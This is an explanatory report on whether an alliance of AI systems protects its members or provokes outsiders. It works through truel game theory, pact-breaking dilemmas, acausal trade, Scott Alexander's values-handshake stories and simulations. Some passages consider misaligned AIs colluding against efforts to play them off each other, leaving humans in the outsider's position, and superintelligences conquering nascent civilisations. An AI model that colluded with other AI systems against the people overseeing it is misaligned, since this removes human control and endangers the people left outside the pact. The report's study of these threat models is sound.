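# Does an alliance of AI systems make its members safe, or does it invite an attacker?

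## Coalitions, outsiders and what it means to be safe

An alliance of AI systems is a group whose members commit to protecting one another. Writers on AI safety disagree about what such an alliance would do for its members. It might make them too strong for anyone to attack, but it might also give outsiders a reason to attack, or fall apart before it protects anyone. Much of their argument draws on game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

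The question matters in practice because AI systems increasingly deal with one another in shared codebases and markets. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), the volume of these dealings could plausibly exceed that of dealings that involve a person. The debate mostly concerns systems more powerful than today's. *A common sense argument for mutually misaligned AGIs*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, starts from a world in which no AI laboratory has a clear lead and many artificial general intelligences of roughly equal ability coexist. Some people hope to keep such systems in check by playing them off against each other, which depends on the systems not allying first.

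### The terms

An agent is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of goals. People, companies and states are agents, but here the agent is usually an AI system. A coalition is any group of agents that acts jointly, for any purpose and any length of time. An alliance is a coalition whose members commit to protecting one another. Two trading programs that work together to keep a price up form a coalition, but they are an alliance only if each also commits to defending the other.

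An outsider is any agent or group that does not belong to the alliance, whether or not it is hostile. Most outsiders want something other than the alliance's defeat, and might leave the alliance alone if they got it. A dedicated opponent is an outsider whose aim is the defeat itself.

This report uses its own term, "collective invulnerability", for the condition in which no outsider, alone or with others, can defeat any member of the alliance. A single exposed member is enough to break the condition, even if the alliance as a whole would survive the loss. If outsiders could defeat a member but hold back because they would lose too much in the fight, the alliance has only deterred them. Deterrence is a weaker kind of safety because it lasts only as long as outsiders expect the losses to be too great. The condition covers only outsiders, so an ally could still defeat a member.

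In the prisoner's dilemma, two parties would both gain by cooperating, yet each does better by refusing, whatever the other does. Kuhn's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates this with two bank robbers in separate cells. If one confesses and the other keeps silent, the prosecutor frees the one who confessed and makes sure the other serves serious time. If both keep silent, both get off lightly, and if both confess, both do worse than that. To confess is to defect, which means to break an agreement, or refuse to cooperate, for one's own gain. From best to worst, the entry calls the four payoffs "temptation" (defecting alone), "reward" (both cooperating), "punishment" (both defecting) and "sucker" (cooperating alone).

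### A duel with three players

The truel, a duel for three, is about the smallest setting that can include both an alliance and an outsider. Three duellists, A, B and C, hit their targets with probability 1, 0.8 and 0.5 respectively. On each turn, a randomly chosen survivor picks a target and fires. This continues until one player remains. In *Choice of Weapons for the Truel*, Ferguson credits this random-order version to Martin Shubik in 1954. In *Distribution of winners in truel games*, Toral and Amengual give general formulas for each player's chance of winning. In *Truels, or the survival of the weakest*, Amengual and Toral tabulate the results for these three accuracies under every choice of targets.

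Anyone can check the numbers by hand. When two players remain, a miss changes nothing, so only the next hit matters, and each player's chance of landing it is proportional to their accuracy. A player with accuracy x therefore beats a player with accuracy y with probability x/(x + y), which *Survival of the Weakest in N-Person Duels and the Maintenance of Variation* (Archetti, 2011) derives in a few lines. So A beats B in 1/1.8 of their duels, or 55.6%. A beats C in 1/1.5, or 66.7%, and B beats C in 0.8/1.3, or 61.5%.

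The opening, with all three players standing, works the same way. The accuracies add up to 2.3, so A lands the first hit with probability 1/2.3, or 43.5%, B with probability 0.8/2.3, or 34.8%, and C with probability 0.5/2.3, or 21.7%. The two remaining players then fight a duel.

It remains to settle who aims at whom. In this game the choice of target has no effect on the chance of hitting. It only decides whom the shooter will face afterwards, and everyone would rather face the weaker opponent. So A aims at B, while B and C both aim at A. If A lands the first hit, A meets C. If B or C lands it, A is out and B meets C. The chances of winning are then:

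- A: 0.435 × 0.667 = 0.290
- B: (0.348 + 0.217) × 0.615 = 0.348
- C: 0.435 × 0.333 + 0.565 × 0.385 = 0.362

A, the best shot, never misses but wins only 29% of the time, while B wins 35% and C, the worst shot, wins 36%. This happens because B and C both aim at A, and A aims at B. These choices form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can do better by switching targets while the others keep theirs.

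The reversal does occur, but not always. Archetti gives the exact conditions under which the weakest player comes out ahead. For A and B as described here, C must hit more than about 48% of the time, so at 50% C only just qualifies. Amengual and Toral map all the combinations in which A never misses, and A is the favourite in the largest share of them. Strong players do worse as more players join, however. In Amengual and Toral's simulations, the most successful accuracy was around 0.45 with four players and fell towards zero as the number of players grew.

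### A pact between the two best shots

Now suppose that A and B agree to remove C before they fight each other, so both aim at C. C keeps aiming at A, which is its better choice whatever the other two do. One of the allies lands the first hit with probability 0.435 + 0.348 = 0.783, which eliminates C and leaves A and B to fight their duel. C hits A first with probability 0.217, and B is left to face C.

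- A: 0.783 × 0.556 = 0.435
- B: 0.783 × 0.444 + 0.217 × 0.615 = 0.482
- C: 0.217 × 0.385 = 0.084

A rises from 29% to about 43%, and B from 35% to 48%. An alliance can therefore protect its members, and here the protection is substantial. The allies have only stopped shooting at each other for a while, and neither has become a better shot or acquired any new defence.

A's chance of winning rises by 14 percentage points and B's by 13, while C's falls by 28, from 36% to 8%. The gains to A and B have to come from C, because exactly one player wins and the three chances must add up to 100%. Real alliances can also create new benefits, for instance by sparing everyone the damage of a fight, and then the members' gain need not be an outsider's loss. But where survival or control is at stake and limited, the truel is the right place to start. It also explains why an outsider who sees a pact coming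 might want to strike before it takes hold.

The pact leaves both allies far from safe. C still eliminates A in 22% of games and B in 8%. Each ally is in more danger from the other, because the agreement lasts only until C is gone. B eliminates A in 35% of games, and A eliminates B in 43%.

### Why each ally is tempted to break it

The pact also has to last that long. Suppose B breaks it and aims at A, while A keeps to it and aims at C. If A hits first, C is out and A and B fight. If B or C hits first, A is out and B fights C. A's chance of winning is 0.435 × 0.556 = 0.242, and B's is 0.435 × 0.444 + 0.565 × 0.615 = 0.541.

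Suppose A breaks the pact and aims at B, while B keeps it. If A lands the first hit, A then faces C; if B lands it, A faces B; if C lands it, A is out and B faces C. A's chance becomes 0.435 × 0.667 + 0.348 × 0.556 = 0.483, and B's becomes 0.348 × 0.444 + 0.217 × 0.615 = 0.288. If both break the pact, the game is the same as it was before the pact.

| | B keeps the pact | B breaks the pact |
|---|---|---|
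| **A keeps the pact** | A 43%, B 48%, C 8% | A 24%, B 54%, C 22% |
| **A breaks the pact** | A 48%, B 29%, C 23% | A 29%, B 35%, C 36% |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. A does better by breaking the pact whether B keeps it (48% against 43%) or breaks it (29% against 24%). B also does better by breaking it, whether A keeps it (54% against 48%) or breaks it (35% against 29%). But if both break it, both do worse than if both had kept it, and C, who was not part of the pact, becomes the favourite.

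For any three accuracies a > b > c with sum s, the pact raises A's chance of winning from (a/s) × a/(a + c) to a/s, and B's from b/s to (b/s) × (1 + c/(b + c)). But each ally would always rather hit the other ally than C, because that leaves the weaker opponent for the final duel. Every random truel between players of unequal accuracy therefore puts the two most accurate in a prisoner's dilemma.

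Fear of retaliation does not save the pact either. In the table, a loyal ally keeps aiming at C even after the other ally has fired at it and missed. If any shot at an ally instead ends the pact at once, B still cannot retaliate against A, because A never misses. A can retaliate against B only when B misses, which happens one time in five. When the draw picks B, staying loyal gives B a 0.8 × 0.444 + 0.2 × 0.482, or 45%, chance of survival, provided that both allies then stay loyal. Betrayal gives B a 0.8 × 0.615 + 0.2 × 0.348, or 56%, chance. The threat of retaliation restrains people who expect to meet again, but a good marksman who fires at an ally usually kills the one who would have retaliated.

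D. Marc Kilgour and Steven J. Brams surveyed many kinds of truel in 1997. *Truel in the Sun* (2020), a popular account of their work, quotes "the fragility of pacts" among the findings that hold across most of them. Two other findings on the list favour restraint. Unlimited ammunition may make cooperation more stable, and an indefinite number of rounds can deter players from trying to get in the last shot.

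A and B lack commitment, a way of binding their future conduct that others can rely on. People usually commit themselves through contracts and courts. Some writers think that sufficiently capable agents could manage without these, through what they call acausal trade. Fox, in *Gems from the Wiki*, defines it as two agents each benefiting by predicting what the other wants and doing it, even if they cannot communicate or affect one another. LessWrong's *Acausal trade* stresses that such agents cannot count on reputation, retaliation or outside enforcement, and cooperate only because each knows that the other can somehow predict its behaviour. The standard illustration, which *Acausal Trade* on the Alignment Forum also uses, is a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of oneself in another universe. The copy reasons the same way and so makes the same choice.

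A and B are not copies, and they can talk. But if each could predict the other so well that neither could break the pact alone, the two outcomes in the table where only one breaks it would be impossible. A would then choose between 43% and 29%, and B between 48% and 35%, so both would keep the pact. Whether any real agents could predict each other that well is an open question, and the EA Forum calls the whole idea speculative.

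### When a rival pact is on offer

Even if an agreement between A and B would be binding, both must first choose it, and C can make offers too. Game theorists study this problem with the core, the set of ways to divide the gains so that no subgroup could do better by leaving and acting on its own. If the core is empty, then under every division some group could do better by leaving.

The truel shows how that can happen. C, facing an 8% chance under the pact between A and B, can propose to A that the two of them shoot at B instead. In Amengual and Toral's table, C's chance then rises to 35%, B's falls to 21%, and A's stays at 43%, with no change even in an exact calculation. A loses nothing by switching, so a small favour from C would be enough to persuade it. But once A and C are both shooting at B, B can invite C to turn on A, which raises B's chance to 35% and C's to 36%. That returns the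 players to the original game, in which A and B would both gain from a pact against C, and the cycle can repeat for as long as they are free to make new offers.

In *Cooperative vs. Non-Cooperative Truels*, Bossert, Brams and Kilgour (2000) formally study the core in a different version of the game, where players never miss, may fire into the air, and care first about surviving and then about which opponents survive. When the players fire in a fixed order over several rounds, and the second and third both most dislike the first, the core is empty. When all fire at once, the core includes the outcome in which everybody holds fire and lives. That is an alliance of all three, so there is no outsider for it to harm. This result assumes that the players can enforce their agreement. When Bossert and colleagues drop that assumption and let each player choose alone, no version of the game has an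 equilibrium in which all three survive.

*Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) applies the same notion to AI. It treats agents built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, as players who sort themselves into groups. A grouping is core-stable if no set of agents could leave together and all be strictly better off. In the paper's worked example, two agents with different skills produce a joint value of 0.21. Adding a third agent contributes about 0.12 in skill but increases the deduction for coordination by about 0.26, so the joint value falls to 0.07. The same formula gives each agent about 0.3 working alone, so no coalition would hold in that example. The benefits of an alliance to its members have to outweigh the effort of maintaining it, and the truel leaves that effort out.

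The truel also assumes that one lucky shot removes a player completely, whereas armies, companies and networks of computers usually wear down gradually. MacKay (2018), in *When Lanchester met Richardson*, describes a three-sided war of attrition in which the outcome depends on what each side wants. If each wants to finish with the largest possible lead over the other two combined, either one side is strong enough to beat both of the others together or all three destroy each other. If each just wants to reduce its current losses, two sides end up firing only at each other and the weakest benefits, much as in the truel. So the advantage of being weak and overlooked can disappear when the others plan far enough ahead. The order of play matters too. In the fixed-order truel that Ferguson describes, the weakest player does best by staying out of the fight, firing into the ground until one of the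 others has fallen.

Writers on advanced AI take four views of this problem. Some argue that capable agents will find ways to keep their agreements, and that the members of an alliance will then be too strong, or too well insured, for anyone to destroy. Others answer that an alliance gives outsiders a motive to unite against it. One reader of *A common sense argument for mutually misaligned AGIs*, for example, predicts that a coalition of partly aligned AIs would provoke a "natural counter-coalition" of misaligned ones. A third group thinks outsiders may not have to do anything, because the members will quarrel over the gains or desert one another first. A fourth fears that the alliance would hold among the AIs and leave people in the position of C.

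## The case that an alliance protects its members

Writers who expect an alliance to protect its members are mostly thinking of AIs far more powerful than today's, which spread out between the stars and eventually meet AIs built elsewhere. An AI that plans for millions of years cannot know whom it will meet, unlike one in a crowded market, which can count its rivals. On this view, an alliance is a form of insurance in which each member gives up something it might have won alone so that it does not lose everything if it meets someone stronger.

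### An AI that cannot know its rank

Scott Alexander's short story *The Demiurge's Older Brother*, posted on his blog Slate Star Codex, begins with an alien society switching on 9-tsiak, an AI whose goal is to maximise a quantity called A. Within milliseconds, 9-tsiak works out that the universe is 12.8 billion years old, so it is almost certainly not the first superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than its makers. A rival even a few days older would have an unbeatable lead and would probably treat 9-tsiak as a nuisance. 9-tsiak could not win a fight against such a rival, but over thousands of years it could build weapons that would inflict heavy losses on the victor. It therefore decides to negotiate its surrender in advance with a simulation of the oldest superintelligence it can imagine, and begins the negotiation with a threat.

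The simulated elder is frightened too. When it woke, it had the same evidence as 9-tsiak and reached the same conclusion, that somebody older was probably out there. The elder describes two star systems a thousand light years apart, with civilisations at about the same stage. An AI that wakes in one of them is either the first, or it is doomed, because the other system produced an AI within the last thousand years and no sign of it has arrived yet. Neither AI can tell which. Both therefore gain by promising that whichever proves stronger will protect the other's goals, so long as this is not too inconvenient. This gives each near-certain survival instead of an even chance of annihilation. They can make the promise before they meet, through the acausal trade described in the previous section.

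The elder also asks 9-tsiak to spare any civilisation that might one day build an AI, and to hide from it, because one such civilisation might be the elder's own creators. The elder promises to destroy any AI that has not agreed to this. Alexander offers the arrangement as a playful answer to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why people see no sign of aliens in such an old and large universe. The pact would cover humanity as well, though whether real AIs would extend an alliance to people is a separate dispute.

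Loquat, a commenter on the story, accepted that existing AIs would make peace with each other, but not that they would protect future ones. An AI weighing the bargain already exists, and nothing it does now can undo that. It could make peace with every AI it meets and still conquer every civilisation that has not yet built one, to prevent new competitors. Loquat compared this to collusion in a market. Such an alliance would still protect its members, but it would keep newcomers out by force.

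### The values handshake

Alexander returned to the idea in an essay, *The Hour I First Believed* (2018). He published it on April Fools' Day and concluded, half-jokingly, that something very like God must exist, but his reasons for an alliance do not depend on that conclusion. In his example, people build an AI whose goal is to turn the universe into paperclips, and aliens in the Andromeda galaxy build one whose goal is to turn it into thumbtacks. If the two fight, each risks losing everything, and both use resources for weapons instead of paperclips or thumbtacks. The loser might wreck what it cannot keep, and the winner might be left so weak that a third party could easily destroy it. As superintelligences, they might also be able to predict the result, which would make fighting pointless.

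An AI that wants paperclips and one that wants thumbtacks could divide the universe, but Alexander thinks that AIs which trusted each other would prefer a values handshake, a merger in which both rewrite themselves as a single successor with a weighted mix of their goals. If both agree that the paperclip AI has a 60% chance of winning a war, the successor makes paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60-40 mix. It can also use each resource for whatever that resource is best suited to make. Suppose one star can yield 10 paperclips or 4 thumbtacks, and another can yield 4 paperclips or 10 thumbtacks. If each AI takes half of each star and they do not trade, they make 7 paperclips and 7 thumbtacks in total. The merged AI makes 10 of each.

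Weighting each parent's goal by its chance of victory does not guarantee a proportional split. Suppose that every lump of matter can make one paperclip or one thumbtack equally well. A successor that values each paperclip at 0.6 and each thumbtack at 0.4 will then make only paperclips, and the weaker parent gets nothing despite its 40% chance of victory. The successor can produce a 60-40 mix if the agreement fixes the quantities, or if the goals have diminishing returns, so that each further paperclip matters less than the last. For example, if value grows with the logarithm of the quantity, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give exactly that mix.

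Even so, such a deal should commit its members to a shared weighting of their goals. A *report on modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* studies agents in parts of the universe that cannot affect one another, where one agent's cooperation is evidence that similar agents elsewhere will cooperate. It proves that they reach a Pareto optimal outcome, in which nobody can gain without somebody else losing, only if they all maximise the same weighted sum of their goals, though they still have to agree on the weights.

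A merger would remove the danger that A and B posed to each other in the truel, since they would have no final duel to fight. They could also present what Alexander calls a completely unified front to any third party, since neither could be bribed or frightened into deserting the other. But neither parent would survive as a separate agent. The merger would protect a share of each parent's goals, which an AI that valued its own continued existence might not count as protection.

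Two AIs with directly opposed goals have little to merge. KT, another reader of the story, asked what happens when one AI wants as much of A as possible and the other wants as little as possible. With equal weights, the two goals cancel out and the successor is indifferent to A. With weights of 60 and 40, it still wants more A, as the stronger parent did, so the weaker parent has in effect surrendered. Alexander's elder allows for this by saying that most value systems are not diametrically opposed.

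### Would everyone join?

Alexander then imagines superintelligences in different universes that model one another and agree to adopt the average of all their values. He argues that joining is always better than staying out, even for a selfish AI, so "every sane superintelligence in the multiverse should join this pact". If that were right, outsiders would largely cease to be a problem, because only irrational superintelligences would stay out.

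Stuart Armstrong replied in the comments on Alexander's essay that there may be several such trade networks, and that humanity would be in only one of them. This is a serious gap in the argument. An AI might be better off in some pact than alone, but that does not mean all AIs would join the same one. Two large alliances would each face an outsider far stronger than any single AI.

Membership might also be worth less as the alliance grows. In the discussion of the earlier story, a reader called rahien.din pointed out that an AI that keeps its promise will have to average its values with those of millions of others, so its own goals count for less with each merger. This doesn't necessarily leave the AI worse off. If a thousand equal AIs pool their resources, one-thousandth of the total is what each had to begin with. But an AI does lose each time it has to share with newcomers that bring almost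 nothing.

Alexander answers that if members are unequal in strength, the pact could give weak members less weight, as in the 60-40 case. Or strong members might agree to give the weak more weight, because each of them might have been the weak one. Several readers objected that weighting goals by power is not the same as being good. Weighting by power also limits the protection, because a member with a millionth of the power would have a millionth of the say in what the merged AI does, including whether to keep that member's creators alive.

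### What the insurance is worth

The value of a pact depends on an AI's attitude to risk. Suppose that two equally strong AIs can either fight for the whole universe or take half each. If an AI's utility (how much it values an outcome) is the square root of its share, it has diminishing returns. Half the universe is worth √0.5, or about 0.71, and the other half adds only about 0.29. A fight offers an even chance of 1 or 0, which is worth 0.5 on average, so the pact is much better. The AI would even settle for a quarter of the universe, since √0.25 is also 0.5. Like someone who buys insurance, it will accept less than its average winnings to avoid the risk of losing everything.

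An AI with linear utility values twice the resources twice as much, so the fight and the pact are both worth 0.5 to it. It places no value on insurance, but it still prefers the pact if war destroys something. If fighting destroys 10% of the universe, the fight is worth 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, compared with 0.5 for the pact.

A commenter called aphyer objected to the story that a paperclip AI with linear goals would rather take a 50.001% chance of a whole universe of paperclips than be certain of half. That is correct if war destroys nothing. If war destroys 10% of the universe, the AI needs a chance of winning above 55.6% to prefer fighting. An AI with square-root utility needs a chance above about 71% even when war destroys nothing.

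An AI with better odds will demand more than half. If its chance of winning is p and war destroys a fraction d, a linear AI will accept no less than p(1 − d), and a square-root AI no less than p²(1 − d). The table lists the smallest shares that a stronger AI, S, and a weaker AI, W, would accept instead of fighting.

| Chance that S wins | Linear utility, war destroys nothing | Linear utility, war destroys 10% | Square-root utility, war destroys nothing |
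|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | S 50%, W 50% | S 45%, W 45% | S 25%, W 25% |
| 60% | S 60%, W 40% | S 54%, W 36% | S 36%, W 16% |
| 90% | S 90%, W 10% | S 81%, W 9% | S 81%, W 1% |

The surplus from peace is what remains after each side gets the minimum it would accept, and the two have to bargain over it. If S has a 60% chance of winning, both AIs have linear utility, and war destroys nothing, the only acceptable deal is Alexander's 60-40 split. If war destroys 10%, S could end up with anything from 54% to 64%. With square-root utility and no destruction, the range is 36% to 84%. In every case, some deal is at least as good as war for both sides, but the weaker side may be protected very little. If S has a 90% chance of winning, a W with square-root utility would accept 1% of the universe.

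Alexander's warning about a third party can be added to the same calculation. If an outsider would defeat the exhausted winner one time in five, the value of fighting for equally strong linear AIs falls from 0.45 to 0.45 × 0.8, or 0.36. The threat of outsiders therefore makes the pact more attractive, if the allies are safer than an exhausted winner would be and their pact does not itself provoke an attack.

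All this assumes that the AIs know their odds, but the story depends on their not knowing. Eponymous, another reader of the story, noticed that an AI can learn something about its odds from the age of the universe. An AI born very early can reasonably guess that it is older than most of the AIs it will meet. Eponymous expected the bargain to include an exchange rate based on age, with the older AI getting a larger share of the surplus. As AIs became better at estimating their odds and less afraid of risk, the older one would get all of it. A reader called Naclador added that the very earliest AIs have little reason to promise anything, though their promises would be worth the most to everyone else.

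The terms also depend on how much damage the weaker side can do. Game theorists call what each party gets if bargaining fails the disagreement point. Luke Perrin, in the same discussion, considered three cases:

- If attack is easy, so that the weaker AI can ruin 99% of its rival's star systems as well as its own, both have almost nothing to fall back on. Perrin expected them to divide everything equally.
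- If the weaker AI can destroy only its own systems, the stronger one keeps most of what it has without a deal, and can demand much more.
- If neither can destroy resources quickly, the weaker AI has nothing to threaten. It can only enjoy what it has until the stronger one arrives.

An alliance therefore protects a weak member best when weak agents can do great harm. But this also makes it hard to protect anyone from an outsider who cannot be deterred.

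Some writers doubt that advanced AIs would have linear goals, which value each additional unit of something as much as the first. Vallstrom (2024), in *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, argues that AIs which meet the conditions for evolution will face the same pressure to cooperate as living things do, and that extra material resources bring diminishing benefits. The second claim is plausible for an AI that wants resources in order to be safe, because a tenth galaxy would add little safety. It is less convincing for an AI that wants paperclips, since its designers may have given it a linear goal.

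### An alliance that takes in the weak

The LessWrong user Ryo argued in 2024 for a "super-cooperative" alliance that is open to weaker agents as well as equals. Its rule is that members treat weaker agents as they would want stronger ones to treat them. A strong AI gains nothing directly from weaker agents, but it earns the protection of any still stronger AI that follows the same rule. Ryo expects this alliance to have more members than any other, because any agent could deduce the rule and follow it without meeting another member.

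An alliance could instead admit only AIs above a certain strength. Ryo answers that stronger AIs could do the same with a higher threshold. An AI that excludes weaker ones has no argument against being excluded by stronger ones. Ryo thinks alliances based on shared goals do no better, because they lead to a war that only one alliance survives, and each AI has a small chance of belonging to that alliance.

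Suppose that sparing weaker agents uses a fraction c of an AI's resources, and that with probability p the AI will one day meet a stronger one that spares those who spared others and takes everything from those who did not. If the AI's utility is linear in resources, sparing the weak leaves it with 1 − c, while not sparing them leaves it with an expected 1 − p, because it loses everything if it meets the stronger AI. It therefore does better by sparing the weak whenever p is greater than c. If a small protected territory for a weak civilisation takes 1% of an AI's resources, a 2% chance of meeting such an enforcer is enough reason to provide it. Ryo makes the same point less formally, asking whether keeping humans in a small "island" would really take much.

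Only enforcers count towards p, because a stronger AI that spares everybody or destroys everybody gives others no reason to behave well. If no AI follows the rule, p is zero and none has a reason to start, so universal selfishness is just as stable as universal cooperation. The argument shows that the alliance could last once enough agents believed in it, but not that they would come to believe in it.

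Ryo thinks AI systems could form an alliance by reasoning alone. This view builds on *acausal normalcy*, the idea that agents with no contact can still converge on shared norms, which helps answer a technical objection that several readers made to *The Hour I First Believed*. If A simulates B perfectly, the simulation has to include B's simulation of A, which includes A's simulation of B, and so on forever. In *acausal normalcy*, the agents instead write arguments or proofs about each other, some of which can establish themselves without an infinite regress. A later section discusses whether real AIs could prove their trustworthiness this way.

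Ryo also has a plan for outsiders who reject the rule. Destruction may be easier than construction, so an alliance that spent its resources on comfort could lose to one that spent them on conquest. The members would therefore put defence first. They would keep weak civilisations in small protected areas that use few resources, pool their knowledge and concentrate on growing strong enough to keep up with aggressive rivals. They would also build what Ryo calls "a sort of super-immune-system", including investigators who look into agents' past behaviour and zero-knowledge proofs, which let an agent prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Members would also monitor one another to stop any of them becoming strong enough to dominate the rest.

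This is the most direct answer to the outsider in any of these texts, but it only lists aims. Ryo doesn't estimate how much defence would be enough, and admits it is not obvious whether completely selfish agents would grow faster.

### Lions that see no dragons

Ryo argued that a sensible lion would join the largest alliance it could find, since there are dragons that can kill lions. In Nathan Helm-Burger's reply, the lion says, "I see no Dragons, only a big empty universe." Some lions might believe in the dragons, but the others would eat the gazelles those lions spared, and their young would multiply faster. Helm-Burger added that the last gazelle would find little comfort in the chance that a vengeful alien may one day punish the lions.

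One objection is that if a lion thinks dragons are unlikely enough, p falls below c and following the rule no longer benefits it. Ryo replies that a lion that lives for billions of years needs to meet only one dragon, and that nobody can rule this out without first solving the Fermi paradox. An uncertain AI might at least take precautions that use few resources, and leave people alive in a world that is neither a disaster nor a paradise. But Ryo concedes that intelligent life may be so rare, and the universe expanding so fast, that an AI could safely ignore the argument.

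Helm-Burger's other objection applies even if the cautious lions are right about the dragons. Suppose the dragons are real but will not arrive for a million years. Greedy lions will outbreed cautious ones in the meantime, and may be the only lions left when the dragons come. Ryo's emphasis on early growth is partly a reply to this, but the greedy lions can still put into growth the resources that cautious lions use to shelter the weak.

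A different commenter argued that members of an alliance have to communicate, settle disputes and check on one another, and that some would use more resources than they could ever contribute. Ryo answers that a weak ally probably takes few resources to look after, and that a strong one can support itself. Supplying and defending a weak ally may take little, but coordination can take more effort as the number of members grows, however weak they are. In Guo, Wu and Yiu's worked example, the added burden of coordinating with a third member outweighed the skill it brought.

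The same commenter asked what happens if an AI knows that it is the strongest anywhere. It has no enforcer to fear, so its p is zero. The second-strongest, if it also knows its rank, can expect no reward from the strongest for good behaviour, so its p is zero too. The same reasoning applies to each AI down the ranking, so none of them spares any other. The commenter compared this to the paradox of the unexpected hanging, in which a prisoner rules out each day for a surprise execution by working back from the last. The alliance avoids this collapse only if every AI, including the strongest, remains unsure of its rank. If cooperating means giving up 1%, the strongest AI would have to be more than 99% sure that it will never meet an enforcer before it could gain by stopping. Better telescopes and longer experience could bring it closer to that level of certainty.

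### A simulation with death and unequal power

Joseph Chu, who took part in the same forum debates, tested a related idea with a computer simulation based on the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which players meet repeatedly and can respond to earlier moves. In Chu's version, a player's points also count as its power, which changes the payoffs in each match. A player whose points fall to zero dies. Any player that defects first against one with a clean record gets an "aggressor" label that others can see.

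Several of the strategies build on two older ones. Tit for Tat cooperates at first and then copies the opponent's last move, while Grim Trigger cooperates until the opponent defects and then defects for good. The main ones in Chu's results are:

- Opportunist, which defects against weaker players and plays Tit for Tat against the rest.
- Enforcer, which plays Tit for Tat but opens by defecting against known aggressors.
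- Avenger, which plays Grim Trigger and also retaliates against aggressors who attacked somebody else.

The cooperative strategies won whenever a game with Avengers went on long enough. Without Avengers, a single Opportunist sometimes outlived everyone else. Enforcers alone did not prevent this, and Chu did not know why. The reason is probably that an Enforcer forgives an aggressor that starts to cooperate, whereas an Avenger never does.

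Chu then replaced the universal label with something closer to an alliance. Two players who cooperated became allies, and anyone who attacked a player became an enemy of all its allies. The cooperative players still won the great majority of games, even when victims had a 50% chance of being mistaken for the attacker, though slightly fewer players survived in that case. Chu thinks cooperative players win because aggressive ones eventually turn on their own allies, get caught and face retaliation from the whole group.

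Cooperative players survived far more often than their opponents, but half to three-quarters of them still died, so cooperation fell well short of making them collectively invulnerable. In the default game of 150 players, about 15 of the 60 cooperative players (25%) were still alive at round 200, compared with less than 1% of the aggressive players. In a game of 50 Avengers and 50 Opportunists, an average of 25 Avengers survived and no Opportunists did.

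Chu acknowledges that the simulation is very simple. Its result depends on all the agents judging each other by whether they attacked first, and one reader asked why they would all use that test rather than another. The simulation also leaves out the dragon, a newcomer too strong for the whole alliance to punish.

Published models differ on whether unequal power helps cooperation. Majeski, in *Asymmetric Power Among Agents and the Generation and Maintenance of Cooperation*, simulated states in five kinds of game, including the prisoner's dilemma, and found that unequal power improved the chances of cooperative agents. *Power asymmetry destabilizes reciprocal cooperation in social dilemmas* reports the opposite for the prisoner's dilemma and for the snowdrift game, in which each player would rather leave the work to the other but would do it alone if necessary. Strategies that respond to differences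 in power, as Opportunist does, had an evolutionary advantage in the repeated snowdrift game but not in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Chu tested only the prisoner's dilemma, which may have put Opportunist at a disadvantage.

Skaggs and Crandall, in *Revisiting the Evolution of Cooperation in Complex Societies*, also let social ties change over time. They found that cooperation and aggression can coexist, whereas in Chu's model the aggressors nearly always die out. The outcome also depends on the mix of players. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies* (2025) describes thousands of tournaments between 195 strategies. Some strategies that had done well in a famous 1980 tournament often failed against a wider range of opponents. Chu's cooperative players needed Avengers, and an alliance of AIs would need members willing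 to fight for a victim even when doing so harms them.

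## The case that an alliance creates its own enemies

The aggressors in Chu's simulation would have attacked somebody whether or not the other players had allied. Critics of alliances worry about agents that would have left the members alone if they hadn't allied. An alliance may hold enough to be worth robbing, and it may frighten the agents it leaves out. If it is also growing, agents that plan to resist it have a reason to act soon.

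### Four kinds of outsider

An opportunist wants what the alliance owns. An excluded rival wanted to join, or fears what the members will do together. An early striker expects the alliance to become too strong to resist, and attacks while it still has a chance. A dedicated opponent wants only the alliance's defeat. An agent can change roles. For example, a rival that fails to get in may become an early striker as the alliance grows.

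| Outsider | What moves it | Would deterrence stop it? | Would admission? | Would payment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunist | The alliance's resources | Yes, if it expects to lose more than it gains | Often, if a member's share is worth more than a raid | Yes, though it may come back for more |
| Excluded rival | Losing out, or fear of the members | Only while the alliance is clearly stronger | Usually | Partly, since money does not remove the fear |
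| Early striker | The expectation of being weaker later | Poorly, since a build-up gives it more reason to hurry | Yes, if it trusts the offer | Only if it trusts the alliance to keep paying |
| Dedicated opponent | The defeat itself | It may wait, but will not give up | No, since it would join in order to betray | No, since it would spend the money on the attack |

The enemies an alliance creates are the rival it excludes and the attacker that strikes early. Even without the alliance, an opportunist might well have attacked the members one by one, and a dedicated opponent may already have been hostile to one of them.

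### Rich and lightly armed

*War, Politics, and the Rise of Nations* (Wang, 2025) formally models the opportunist. The model has three nations: a superpower, S, and two weaker ones, A and B. Each spends part of its wealth on military force. S can fight A and B together, or ally with one against the other. A side's chance of winning is its share of all the force in the war, and the winners divide what the losers have left.

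Suppose that A and B each have a force of 1, S has a force of 3, and allies lose nothing by having to work together. S then beats A and B together 3 times in 5, or 60% of the time. If A joins S, they beat B 4 times in 5, or 80%. Under Wang's inequalities, the outcome now depends on how rich S is, after all three have paid for their forces:

- If S is less than twice as rich as A, it attacks both A and B, because an ally would take half the loot.
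- If S is between two and six times as rich, it has more to protect and wants an ally. A is willing, and they attack B.
- If S is more than six times as rich, A and B unite against it, even though they will win only 40% of the time.

Wang stresses that alliances can switch suddenly at such tipping points after a long period of apparent stability. The model is about nations that want only wealth, but it implies two dangers for an alliance of AIs. If A and B are the alliance, they are most at risk when they are rich compared with a stronger outsider. If S is an alliance, its wealth can unite everyone else against it even when they are likely to lose.

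Recruiting more members does surprisingly little to deter an opportunist of this kind. Suppose an alliance has n members, each with force f and wealth v, and an attacker with force F risks its own wealth w. By Wang's rule for the odds, the attacker wins nv with probability F/(F + nf), and otherwise loses w. Its expected gain is

n(Fv − fw)/(F + nf),

which is positive whenever F/w is greater than f/v. The size of the alliance, n, does not appear in that condition. An attack pays if the attacker has more force for each unit of wealth than the members have.

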